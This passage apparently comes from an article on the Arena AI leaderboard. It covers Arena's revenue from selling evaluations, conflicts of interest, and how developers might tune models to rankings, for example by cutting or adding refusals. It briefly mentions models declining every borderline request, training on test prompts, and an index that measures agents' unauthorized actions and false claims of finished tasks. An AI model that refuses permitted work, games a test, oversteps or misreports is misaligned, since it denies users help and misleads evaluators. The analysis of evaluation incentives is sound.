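Developers gain enough from a high rank to make tuning to the prompt mix a concern. Willison wrote in 2025 that investors were already using these scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

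Arena now has a commercial stake of its own. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026, more than three times the December rate. The money comes from AI Evaluations, which sells AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that customers pay by usage, so the income isn't guaranteed to recur.

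Arena earns money from companies it ranks. That is a conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that paying customers get better scores, and Arena would be taking an enormous risk by favoring them, since its business depends on people trusting the ranking. The more immediate concern is that if the analysis breaks results down by type of prompt, a developer could see exactly where its model loses votes, and refusals would be easy to fix. A company that wants to build a better product needs the same information, so Arena can't sell it for that purpose without also helping developers tune their models to win votes.

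### Would category scores help?

Publishing separate rankings for each kind of prompt makes tuning easier to notice. If a model gained 10 points overall by refusing less, readers could see that it had not improved on coding or mathematics. But the developer still benefits from the 10 points as long as the overall table stays at the top of the page.

Category tables also give companies many more chances to announce that they came first in something, because there are dozens of categories. In Arena's November ranking for software and IT, first and second place are just 1 point apart. Luck also affects scores more in small categories. Suppose a developer tests 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, of which 5%, or 150, are in some category. If it publishes the version with the best score in that category, that score will be about 49 points too high on average. If it instead chooses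 the version with the best overall score, the overall score will be about 11 points too high.

A ranking fitted only to refusal-triggering prompts would give developers the strongest incentive to tune. Raising a model's win rate on those prompts from 20% to 50% adds 10 points to its score in the overall ranking, but would add 241 in the refusal-only ranking.

The incentive gets weaker if prompts are labeled so that the headline ranking can leave these ones out. But refusing more would then not lower a model's place in that ranking, so a developer worried about bad publicity might let its model decline every borderline request.

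Separate rates for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones deal with this better, because they penalize both refusing too much and refusing too little. Arena doesn't yet offer such a pair. Its Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, covers AI agents and measures problems such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. None of the signals named in the announcement measures refusals.

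Developers can tune to these rates as well, which is fine if it means fewer needless refusals and more justified ones, but not if they train on the test prompts themselves. To prevent this, whoever runs the tests would have to keep some prompts private and replace them regularly, which is harder when the companies being tested also pay for the tests.
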